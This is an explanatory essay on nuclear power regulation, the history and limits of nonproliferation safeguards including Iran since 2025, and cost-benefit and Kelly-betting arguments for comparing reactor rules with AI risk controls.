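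The most detailed attempt to separate the causes of rising construction costs is *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design*, which Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues published in *Joule* in 2020. They divided the cost of American plants into individual items and modelled why each one changed. More than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors outside the standard reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. Companies paid more when they built the same design again. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explain only part of that increase. On recent projects, workers did as little as one-thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry expected.

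People who defend the regulators often cite this paper, and it counts against the idea that safety rules explain everything. But regulation can cause some "soft" costs too. Some supervisors are on site because the rules require someone to check and document each weld, and workers lose time waiting for approvals or redoing work to match the paperwork. Other delays come from late drawings, missing parts and bad planning. The researchers could measure the slowdown more easily than they could determine who was to blame.

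Both industry problems and regulation contributed to the delays and cost overruns at the Vogtle project in Georgia. Its two new reactors cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion, and started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Westinghouse, the designer, had not finished the detailed design when construction began. Westinghouse also relied on a factory that had trouble producing the large prefabricated sections, and went bankrupt in 2017. The NRC required changes to the outer building so it could survive a plane crash. Because the licence tied the builders to a detailed approved design, they also had to seek amendments for some fairly small changes.

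China built four reactors of the same basic design as Vogtle's, and those were also years late, which suggests that a new design is hard to build under any regulator. China has since built reactors in about five to seven years each, at reported costs far below Vogtle's. Its builders are state companies with cheap state loans and a steady stream of orders. South Korea also kept one group of suppliers busy on nearly identical plants. Its record is not straightforward evidence for lighter oversight, however, because it had to shut down reactors in 2012 and 2013 after investigators found forged safety certificates for parts.

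American companies had no such stream of orders. Electricity demand had grown by about 7% a year before 1973, and utilities ordered plants to match. Then growth fell to 2 or 3%, and utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. By the time builders started on Vogtle in Georgia, many experienced workers had retired and the country no longer had the heavy forges for large reactor vessels, so Vogtle's came from South Korea. Safety rules contributed to the long gap in construction, but utilities that didn't need more electricity had no reason to buy reactors at any price.

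### Deaths from the reactors nobody built

Our World in Data, a research site based in Oxford, estimates that accidents and air pollution cause about 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity from coal, 2.8 from gas and 0.03 from nuclear power. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year. At those rates, producing that much electricity would kill about 194 people a year with coal, 22 a year with gas, and one person every four years or so with nuclear power.

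The nuclear figure uses fairly low estimates for Chernobyl. Estimates that apply the linear model to everyone in Europe who received a tiny dose go as high as about 60,000 eventual deaths. Reactors worldwide have generated roughly 100,000 terawatt-hours, so even that number adds only 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, still far below coal and well below gas. Someone can therefore fully accept the linear model and still conclude that replacing coal with reactors saves lives.

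The coal figure is probably too high for modern American plants, because it comes from older European data and newer plants filter out more of the pollution. But the gap is so large that even a much lower coal figure would not close it. In 2013, Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution worldwide since 1971. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's reactor closures, which began in 2011, caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more.

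It's harder to say how many Americans died because of *regulation*. That depends on which of the cancelled reactors would have been built under lighter rules, and what ran in their place. Where a utility cancelled a plant because nobody needed the electricity, nothing replaced it and nobody died. But regulation could have caused many deaths even if it explains little of the collapse. If it stopped 20 of the more than 100 cancelled reactors, and those would have replaced coal, up to 3,900 more people died each year for as long as the coal plants ran.

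Some effective altruists complain that the NRC almost ignores these deaths, and they have a point, because a reactor that is never built counts as perfectly safe. This part of the critics' case holds up best, and it doesn't depend on whether they are right about construction costs.

### The rules since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The order aims to expand American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. It asked the NRC to reconsider both the linear model and ALARA, and to consider fixed radiation limits instead. According to *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026), the order described the linear model and ALARA as lacking "sound scientific basis."

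The NRC refused the larger part of this request. Its proposal of 1 July 2026 keeps the linear model, because the agency found no alternative that scientists agree on and that regulators could use. It also found no scientific basis for a fixed dose below which cancer risk disappears. The proposal would, however, replace ALARA, a general duty to reduce doses, with specific duties at specific levels. For example, operators would have to train any worker likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year and measure the doses of anyone likely to receive more than 0.5 rem. They could decline to add further protection by showing that it costs too much, and the NRC offers its figure of $5,200 per person-rem as an example of a cutoff.

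This comes close to what ALARA was supposed to be, as the shielding example shows. Katy Huff, a former assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" and keep the rule, according to McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the industry, also thinks the NRC should improve ALARA instead of abolishing it. The agency considered clarifying the rule but decided that this wouldn't change people's habits.

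The legal dose limits stay mostly the same, at 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. NRC chairman Ho Nieh says the agency is only "removing the ambiguity." The industry's trade association expects doses to stay low, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive anyway. But the limits matter more without ALARA. Workers now average far less than 5 rem a year, but one who received that dose every year for 40 years would have about a 12% chance of dying from cancer caused by the job, based on the NRC's risk figure. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, says the United States may need to match the international recommendation of an average of 2 rem a year if ALARA goes.

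Higley doesn't defend everything people have done in ALARA's name. A worker in a full protective suit and respirator moves more slowly, and heat stress could hurt them more than a small dose of radiation would.

The main change for people outside the plant would raise a standard for radioactive emissions from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year for a hypothetical person living at the property line. Under the linear model, that person's added risk of fatal cancer over 70 years would be about 0.1%, compared with 0.04% now. Actual neighbors live farther away and would receive less. Someone who accepts the comparison with coal should have little trouble accepting this small risk. The proposal would also let companies apply for higher public limits case by case, so its eventual effect is harder to predict.

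Experts on radiation limits don't divide into the usual camps. E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026) describes a survey of radiation protection professionals in which 61% wanted to keep the worker limit unchanged, but 53% thought the public limit should be raised. In *Annual radiation limits are biological*, Devanney complains that the Idaho report made no recommendation about the linear model.

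Public comment on the proposal closed on 31 August 2026. The executive order had asked for final rules within 18 months, by late November. The NRC does not seem to have issued a final radiation rule by early December, so ALARA still applies to commercial plants. The Department of Energy has already dropped ALARA for the reactors it oversees, without first asking for public comment.

Other changes are further along. In October, the NRC finished its rule on designs that the Energy or War Department has already tested. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. In November, the NRC announced a rule that limits its independent safety advisers to new or especially important safety questions, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear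 Licensing* (2026). It also proposed a 553-page rewrite of reactor licensing in July, which Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026) suggests may be the most consequential in a generation. If slow licensing was a large part of the problem, these rules should affect costs much more than the end of ALARA will.

### The case against hurrying

The NRC's radiation proposal lists global competition in "energy-intensive technologies like artificial intelligence" among the factors that demand urgent action. This supports part of the argument Guerra and Khlaaf made eight months earlier in *Fission for Algorithms*.

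They object that governments are questioning the linear model and ALARA without a tested replacement, and that the White House is reducing the regulator's independence at the same time. They fear that political pressure will tilt cost-benefit calculations towards accepting more radiation. The usual justification for exposing people to some risk from a reactor is that the public gets electricity, and they think this fails if the plant exists to power one company's data centers. AI companies are also investing in the reactor companies they plan to buy from, so they have a financial interest as both investors and customers.

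The NRC's decision to keep the linear model addresses one of these fears, and the agency's cost estimates don't assume that anyone will exceed the current dose limits. Supporters of reform such as the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, would add that the old practice wasn't scientific either. In their view, ALARA was meant to balance costs and benefits but came to mean cutting doses for its own sake, which can do more harm than good. Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about who benefits is less convincing than it first looks, because a data center that doesn't get its electricity from a reactor will probably get it from the grid or from gas turbines, and people nearby will breathe the pollution.

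Their worry about independence is harder to answer. The NRC can be right about ALARA and still have reached its conclusion because the president told it what to examine. The public has no easy way to tell whether the agency judged the matter independently, and Guerra and Khlaaf warn that an accident after rushed approvals could permanently destroy trust in nuclear power.

Guerra and Khlaaf also oppose using language models to write licensing documents, as Microsoft and some nuclear companies propose. Companies say the models produce drafts for engineers to check. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that engineers come to understand why a plant is safe by writing the safety case, and that a tiny mistake in it can have very large consequences. AI models have improved a lot since they wrote this, so mistakes may be becoming less of a problem. But even with a good draft, it would be a problem if an engineer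 signed a safety case without having worked through it.

AI companies want between 5 and 50 gigawatts of extra power by 2028, but a large reactor supplies only about one gigawatt and would arrive years too late. Small modular reactors, which companies hope to make in factories, are supposed to be quicker to build, but Guerra and Khlaaf count only five in operation worldwide. Looser rules can't do much for a data center that needs power in two years. They might help plants that open in the late 2030s, but the NRC had time to debate ALARA for those plants at a normal pace.

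If the change does let workers' doses creep up, people outside the industry may not notice for a while, because the same proposal would require plants to report less about the doses they measure.

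## Did nonproliferation controls keep the bomb from spreading?

People who want to control AI the way governments control the bomb usually assume that controlling the bomb worked. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy told reporters he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. What looks like a large success owes a lot to American alliances, sanctions, threats and the difficulty of building a bomb, as well as to the Nonproliferation Treaty and its inspectors, and the first attempt at international control failed completely.

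### The plan that failed in 1946

Early in 1946, the US State Department asked a group of consultants led by Robert Oppenheimer how the world might control atomic energy. The consultants doubted that inspections alone would be enough. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), they proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still have licensed power reactors. Any government that ran its own enrichment plant would be breaking the rules, so nobody would need to prove what the plant was for.

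The consultants relied more on openness and Soviet cooperation than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, wanted tougher terms. On 14 June he told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead," according to Williams (2005). Baruch added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators and insisted that no country could escape it with a Security Council veto. He also wanted Soviet uranium surveyed at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage.

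Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons, destroy the existing ones within three months and keep the veto. Each side wanted the other to go first. In December, ten members of the UN's negotiating commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not go ahead without Soviet support.

By September, Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, had recognized the problem. He thought the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its secret research and the size of its uranium deposits, and that Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the Americans gave up anything. Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to a study that Hatz cites.

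A fairer plan would probably have failed too. By August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for many years, so they saw little reason to give it up. Zaidi and Dafoe also write that inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Soviet leaders thought they needed to survive, a problem that better diplomacy wouldn't have removed. They had much less Soviet evidence than American evidence, but Gromyko wrote forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

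### Why the treaty did better

The NPT required much less of the countries that already had bombs. By 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union each had thousands of warheads, and neither had to destroy them by any date or admit inspectors. Both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and Moscow was most concerned about West Germany. The Security Council would deal with violators, and its permanent members kept the vetoes that Baruch had wanted to abolish. Countries without bombs got promises of technology and disarmament, and some assurance that their neighbors would accept the same limits.

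Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible for superintelligent AI than one powerful monopoly. That seems right, but the NPT was feasible partly because the two strongest countries were restraining everyone else. A treaty under which the United States and China restrained themselves on AI would be closer to the plan that failed in 1946.

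### How safeguards work

Safeguards start when a member without nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA all its nuclear material and the design of every plant that handles it. The member has to send the first information about a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. Inspectors use the design to divide the plant into areas where they can measure the nuclear material going in and out.

Operators then keep accounts, much as a shop does with its stock. The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary gives the equation:

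MUF = PB + X − Y − PE

MUF is "material unaccounted for." PB is the amount the operator measured at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount the operator measured at the end.

Inspectors check for missing nuclear material by comparing a plant's records with the material present. This is easy at a power reactor, because fuel comes in large assemblies that inspectors can count, and the difference should be zero. In a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as powder, gas or liquid, some of it sticks to the pipes and every measurement is slightly off. The difference is almost never zero, so inspectors have to judge whether it is too large to be explained by residue and measurement error.

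International inspectors judge missing nuclear material against the "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or low-enriched uranium containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235. These thresholds are arguably too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US Department of Energy has acknowledged that 4 kilograms could be enough for a bomb.

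Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium. It takes in 800, ships 795 and finds 197 at the end:

MUF = 200 + 800 − 795 − 197 = 8 kilograms

The plant's records show a bomb's worth of material missing, but the IAEA expects an error of about 1% when this kind of plant balances its material accounts, or roughly 8 kilograms here. Even if nobody took anything, there would be about a 16% chance of a gap at least this large.

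The IAEA's 2001 glossary suggests setting the alarm so that error alone triggers it no more than 5% of the time, which keeps inspectors from accusing honest operators too often. In this plant, the alarm would then go off at a gap of about 13 kilograms. A theft of 8 kilograms would have only about a 26% chance of triggering it. For that chance to reach 90%, the thief would have to take about 23 kilograms, almost three bombs' worth. For a plant ten times larger, about the size of the one Japan has spent decades building at Rokkasho, all these amounts are ten times larger.

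The accounts are much more reliable at an enrichment plant, where the IAEA expects an error of 0.2%. Based on Holdren's figures for fuel, that error is about 3 kilograms of uranium-235 at a plant that supplies one large reactor, far below the 75 kilograms that count as significant. The bigger danger is that a government will build a second plant in secret, or expel the inspectors and keep enriching.

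Because the accounts leave gaps, inspectors also use seals and cameras. They can seal a reactor core or a storage container, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, they don't have to measure everything again. When they visit, they compare the operator's books with the government's reports, count and weigh items, test the operator's instruments, and send samples to a laboratory. A government that wants to cheat might replace real fuel with dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

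The faster someone could turn nuclear material into bomb parts, the more often inspectors need to check it. The IAEA estimates that this would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Its 2001 glossary set matching goals for inspectors, who should detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, of the same materials in spent fuel within three months, and of low-enriched or natural uranium within a year. Monthly checks give little warning for metal, which could be converted before the next check. The IAEA has since moved towards a separate plan for each country.

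Inspections show whether a government's declaration is correct, but they help much less if the government leaves something out, as Iraq did. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its declared site at Tuwaitha without finding a violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a large secret enrichment programme, some of it at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings they had no routine reason to enter.

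The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplementary agreement that countries can choose to accept. Those that do must declare much more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts, and admit inspectors at short notice to places that hold no declared material. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces to collect particles that reveal past enrichment. The IAEA counted 136 countries with a protocol in force by about 2021. The agency will conclude that *all* nuclear material in a country is in peaceful use only if the country has a protocol in force.

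### The record

Six countries had the bomb by about 1967: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states and, apparently, Israel. Four more have built one since. India, Pakistan and South Africa did so outside the treaty, while North Korea was a member when it began work on its bomb. No country has joined them since North Korea's first test in 2006, though many more now have the industry to build one. Around thirty countries have considered or started a weapons programme, and most stopped.

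South Africa went furthest before stopping. It built six bombs, dismantled them around 1990, joined the NPT in 1991 and disclosed the program in 1993. It disarmed because the Soviet threat was fading, the war in Angola had wound down, and apartheid was nearing its end, reasons that had little to do with the treaty. But joining the treaty let the government prove it had disarmed, because inspectors could check years of enrichment records against the remaining uranium.

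Safeguards failed in Iraq because inspectors saw nothing, but in North Korea they saw the problem early, and better accounting would not have prevented the bomb. North Korea joined the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. Within months, their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA took the matter to the Security Council in 1993. Governments bargained with North Korea and threatened it for a decade, but it left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

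### How much credit does the treaty deserve?

The countries most willing to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were often those that had no wish for a bomb. Ireland, whose diplomats did much to start the negotiations, would surely have no nuclear weapons even without the NPT. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for this by controlling for each government's existing attitude to nonproliferation. They found that members were still less likely to pursue weapons. This is decent evidence that the treaty itself matters, though governments' private intentions are hard to measure.

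Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro put more weight on alliances. They argue that a country builds a bomb only if it faces a serious threat, has no reliable protector and is strong enough to discourage an attack while it is still building. This fits Japan and West Germany, which had American protection. It also fits South Korea, whose president started a secret programme in the early 1970s when the United States was withdrawing troops. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 because American officials put heavy pressure on him.

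Nicholas Miller, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), argues that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. The countries that went ahead had the least to lose, so judging sanctions by those cases alone underrates them. Many programmes also failed through bad management, according to Jacques Hymans. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge equipment and left much of it in boxes.

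Military force has had the most mixed results. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, found that the weapons effort had been drifting before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein afterwards gave far more money and staff to a secret programme, which inspectors missed.

The treaty probably had a moderate effect on its own and made the other pressures more effective. To apply pressure, an ally or a sanctions committee needs a rule that someone has broken and evidence of the breach, and safeguards often supply both. A similar treaty for AI, without anything like American protection or sanctions behind it, would probably achieve less than the nuclear record suggests.

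### Who may enrich?

India has never signed the NPT, and its officials have called the system "nuclear apartheid." The inspections are unequal. In the five nuclear-weapon states, the IAEA checks only selected facilities, and the governments may withdraw material from them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks on particular items. In 2008 the main exporting countries let India buy reactors and fuel, although it had tested bombs and stayed outside the treaty. Countries that had kept their promise not to build bombs for decades could reasonably wonder what they had gained by it.

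Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states that agreed not to build nuclear weapons arguably gained neighbors without them. A more equal system could easily have led to more nuclear states, since the five recognized nuclear powers weren't going to disarm. But letting only those five keep their weapons also creates practical problems, because the IAEA depends on governments volunteering for its stricter inspections.

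Limits on enrichment annoy many of the same governments. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became very reluctant to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology. The United States also asks some customers to renounce both, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009. A country that joined the Nonproliferation Treaty for Article IV's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy may see these limits as a change of terms after signing.

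Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced threats. Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to do so, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny and make a country depend on foreign suppliers. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because civilian help also includes training and research laboratories. Inspectors can check power reactors more easily than other civilian technology, so exporters have good reason to sell reactors freely and restrict enrichment technology, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not distinguish between the two.

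### Iran since June 2025

Iran has been in the NPT since 1970 and has always claimed a right to enrich uranium. Exiles revealed a secret enrichment site in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited enrichment to 3.67%, but the United States left the agreement in 2018. By 2021 Iran was enriching to 60% and had stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel started bombing that morning, and the United States joined later in the 12-day campaign. The inspectors have still not seen the plant, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains uranium.

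By the IAEA's count, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing started. It contained about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Under the 2001 goals, inspectors should have checked the uranium every month. By November 2026 they had not seen it for 17 months, and Iran had not disclosed what happened to it.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. They probably delayed any bomb, but as a result nobody outside Iran knows where the most dangerous material is. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

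The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the American war was still going on in November. Reports differ on whether this war has included attacks on nuclear facilities. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* lists them among the targets, while the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post mentions no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025.

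Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. It argues that the United States, as a member of the IAEA's board, will get whatever inspectors learn and could use it to choose targets. The same dilemma arose in 1946, and after two attacks the fear is not absurd. But Iran was already restricting inspectors in 2021, so the attacks can't be the whole explanation. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has repeatedly said there is no technical reason to keep his staff out.

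The quarrel also caused the NPT Review Conference, where members normally assess the treaty every five years, to fail. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes how conference president Do Hung Viet spent four weeks cutting a 13-page draft to eight pages. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." Iran refused, and objected that an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities had been removed. On 22 May Viet gave up without putting the text forward.

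Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian power plant, and the United States had blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), three conferences in a row had never failed before. This time Iran was one problem, and another was that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists among the lost passages the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely doesn't entitle these states to keep their weapons indefinitely.

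The failure does not change members' legal obligations, and 191 states still belong to the treaty. It matters more as a sign of how little the nuclear powers will now offer in return for other states' restraint. It may also make withdrawal easier for a government to defend at home. On 23 November, Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) quoted Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the Iranian parliament's national security committee, as saying that parliament would quickly pass a law to leave the NPT if the country's leaders decided to. Iran's safeguards agreement lasts only while Iran is a member, so inspectors could lose their legal right to look for the missing uranium three months after Iran gives notice.

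## Can someone consistently want looser rules for reactors and stricter rules for AI?

Yes, if the same standard supports both positions. The easiest way to check is to write down a standard and put numbers into it.

### One rule for every technology

A simple rule, close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, is that a control is worth having if the reduction in the chance of disaster, times the loss, exceeds the benefits people give up:

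Δp × L > B

Δp is how much the control lowers the chance of disaster, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and B is the benefit given up. The numbers below are rough, and some are only assumptions, but they show which input changes the conclusion.

Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, with two very large releases of radiation, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. So suppose each reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an accident every year, and that the accident costs $500 billion, including deaths, which is more than twice the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. A safety system that cuts the chance to 1 in 100,000 then prevents $45 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth buying at $10 million a year but not at $100 million.

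If the rules are so expensive that the company gives up on the reactor, the chance of an accident falls to zero, which is worth $50 million a year. But if a coal plant runs instead, it kills about 194 people a year at the death rates given earlier. At the NRC's $9 million per life, that is a loss of $1.75 billion, or 35 times the gain. Even a tenth of that loss would be more than three times the gain. For the gain to match the full loss, the yearly chance of an accident would have to be about 0.35%. At that rate, the world's roughly 440 reactors would have a disaster bigger than Fukushima about every eight months.

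In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use for safety rules. At that value, removing a 1% chance that everyone dies is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per person. This calculation doesn't count future generations.

Suppose a control halves a 1% chance of extinction over the next decade, a benefit worth $50,000 per person. Suppose it also slows economic growth by one percentage point a year for ten years, after which the economy catches up. People lose 1% of a year's output in the first year, 2% in the second and so on, for a total of 55% of a year's output. That is about $47,000 each, so the control's benefit only slightly exceeds its cost.

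| Control | Change in the chance of disaster | Loss | Value of the control | Benefits forgone | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor: an extra safety system | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 a year | $500 billion | $45 million a year | $10 million a year | Yes |
| Reactor: rules that stop construction, with coal instead | 1 in 10,000 to zero a year | $500 billion | $50 million a year | $1.75 billion a year | No |
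| AI: halve a 1% risk of extinction | 1% to 0.5% | $10 million per person | $50,000 per person | $47,000 per person | Barely |
| AI: halve a 0.1% risk of extinction | 0.1% to 0.05% | $10 million per person | $5,000 per person | $47,000 per person | No |
| AI: halve a 1% risk of a reactor-sized disaster | 1% to 0.5% | $500 billion | $7 per American | $47,000 per person | No |

The case for stricter AI rules depends mostly on the size of the possible loss. Anyone who believes the worst AI disaster would be no bigger than the worst reactor accident should oppose strict rules for both technologies, because the same control would then be worth only a few dollars. But even if the loss could be huge, someone who puts the total risk from AI at 0.1% should also reject this control, because it costs nine times what it is worth.

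The benefits of AI are also easy to underestimate. About 0.9% of Americans die each year. If AI medicine would have cut deaths by a tenth throughout the decade, the control leads to the deaths of about 0.9% of the population, in addition to the lost growth. At $10 million a life, that is another $90,000 per person. Most of those people would be old, and many economists would assign a lower value to their lives, but the control still fails the cost-benefit test at $5 million a life.

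A control also has to lower the risk. A rule that only produces paperwork has a Δp of zero, so it isn't justified however terrible the disaster would be. Gilson (2026), in an account for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effect of spending and other factors. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing AI risk was slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the scenarios, the best amount was zero, because the risk was negligible or the money wouldn't have reduced it.

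American reactor law already follows the rule in part. The NRC may normally order a change at a plant it has already licensed only if the change substantially increases safety or security and the increase justifies the cost, according to eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. But a federal court ruled in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what counts as "adequate protection", as ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* explains. Someone could want the same arrangement for AI, with a minimum that companies must meet at any price and cost-benefit analysis for requirements beyond it. They could still think the NRC sets its minimum for reactors too high.

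### Never bet everything

Scott Alexander defended both views in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, his March 2023 reply to Aaronson. He accepted Aaronson's point about nuclear power and agreed that a world that invents gasoline, refrigerants and medicines, and sometimes does harm with them, is far better than one that never tries. He disagreed with Aaronson about how much to stake on any one technology.

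In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler should stake to make their money grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a win pays as much as the gambler staked, the best fraction of their money to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. For a bet on heads with a coin that comes up heads 75% of the time, that is 0.75 − 0.25, or half.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and bets on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. If they bet everything on heads five times in a row, they have a 24% chance of finishing with $32,000 and a 76% chance of finishing with nothing. If they bet half their money each time, they can't go broke. Five losses would leave them with $31, and they have about a 63% chance of finishing with more than $2,500. Betting everything has the higher average, about $7,600 against $3,050, but that average comes entirely from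 the 24% of cases in which they never lose. If they bet everything on twenty flips in a row, they would have about a 0.3% chance of having any money left.

Alexander applied this to civilization. "Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%," he wrote, even if the odds are good. If people develop ten technologies in a row that each have a 50% chance of destroying the world, humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten. A reactor accident loses only part of the stake. The Soviet Union lost a city and a stretch of farmland at Chernobyl, but it and other countries kept running reactors and changed how they ran them.

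The 50% figure matters a lot. At a 1% risk for each technology, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, and many people would accept those odds for ten inventions as useful as electricity. A hundred such inventions at 1% each, however, would leave a 37% chance of survival.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, reached a similar position without the coin example. They distinguish recoverable harm from ruin, which is permanent. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably be fine, but taking it 10,000 times brings a 63% chance of ruin. So they reserve the precautionary principle for harm that can spread everywhere and can't be undone, and they use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for everything else, including nuclear power.

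Well before ChatGPT, Taleb and colleagues took nearly the position that critics call inconsistent. They accept nuclear power in small quantities, as long as its dangers stay local, but they would apply the precautionary principle if the world used it on a very large scale, which they don't define.

### How bad is losing everything?

Several of Alexander's readers pointed out that the Kelly rule assumes a particular attitude to loss. A gambler who values every dollar equally should bet everything each time, because that gives the highest average winnings. Kelly's formula suits a gambler who cares about the logarithm of their wealth, so that doubling from $1,000 matters as much as doubling from $1 million. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so for this gambler no prize can make up for any chance of going broke.

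Taken literally, the Kelly rule forbids the 1% technologies as firmly as the 50% ones. It would also forbid reactors if anyone could describe a one-in-a-billion way for them to end civilization. Taleb and colleagues run into the same difficulty because they treat ruin as an infinite loss, which would justify any control, however burdensome. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept the theory but doubt that it has clear consequences for AI. Powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, so its benefits could be infinite too. Restricting AI in democracies might also do little to lower the risk if authoritarian countries kept developing it.

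Alexander's argument works better as a reminder that nobody would be left to enjoy the gains after extinction than as a formula for how much risk to accept. To set a limit on risk, people have to treat the loss as finite, and the limit then depends enormously on their attitude to risk.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his model, people should keep using it as long as the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, here 10, exceeds the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. That value is about 6 for an average American today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money. When it eventually reaches 10, they should stop using the AI.

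With the logarithmic attitude, the value of life rises slowly, so people run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer, and accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that time. With a somewhat stronger dislike of risk, which economists often assume, they stop after four and a half years and accept a 4% chance. With an even stronger dislike of risk, they accept a 2% chance.

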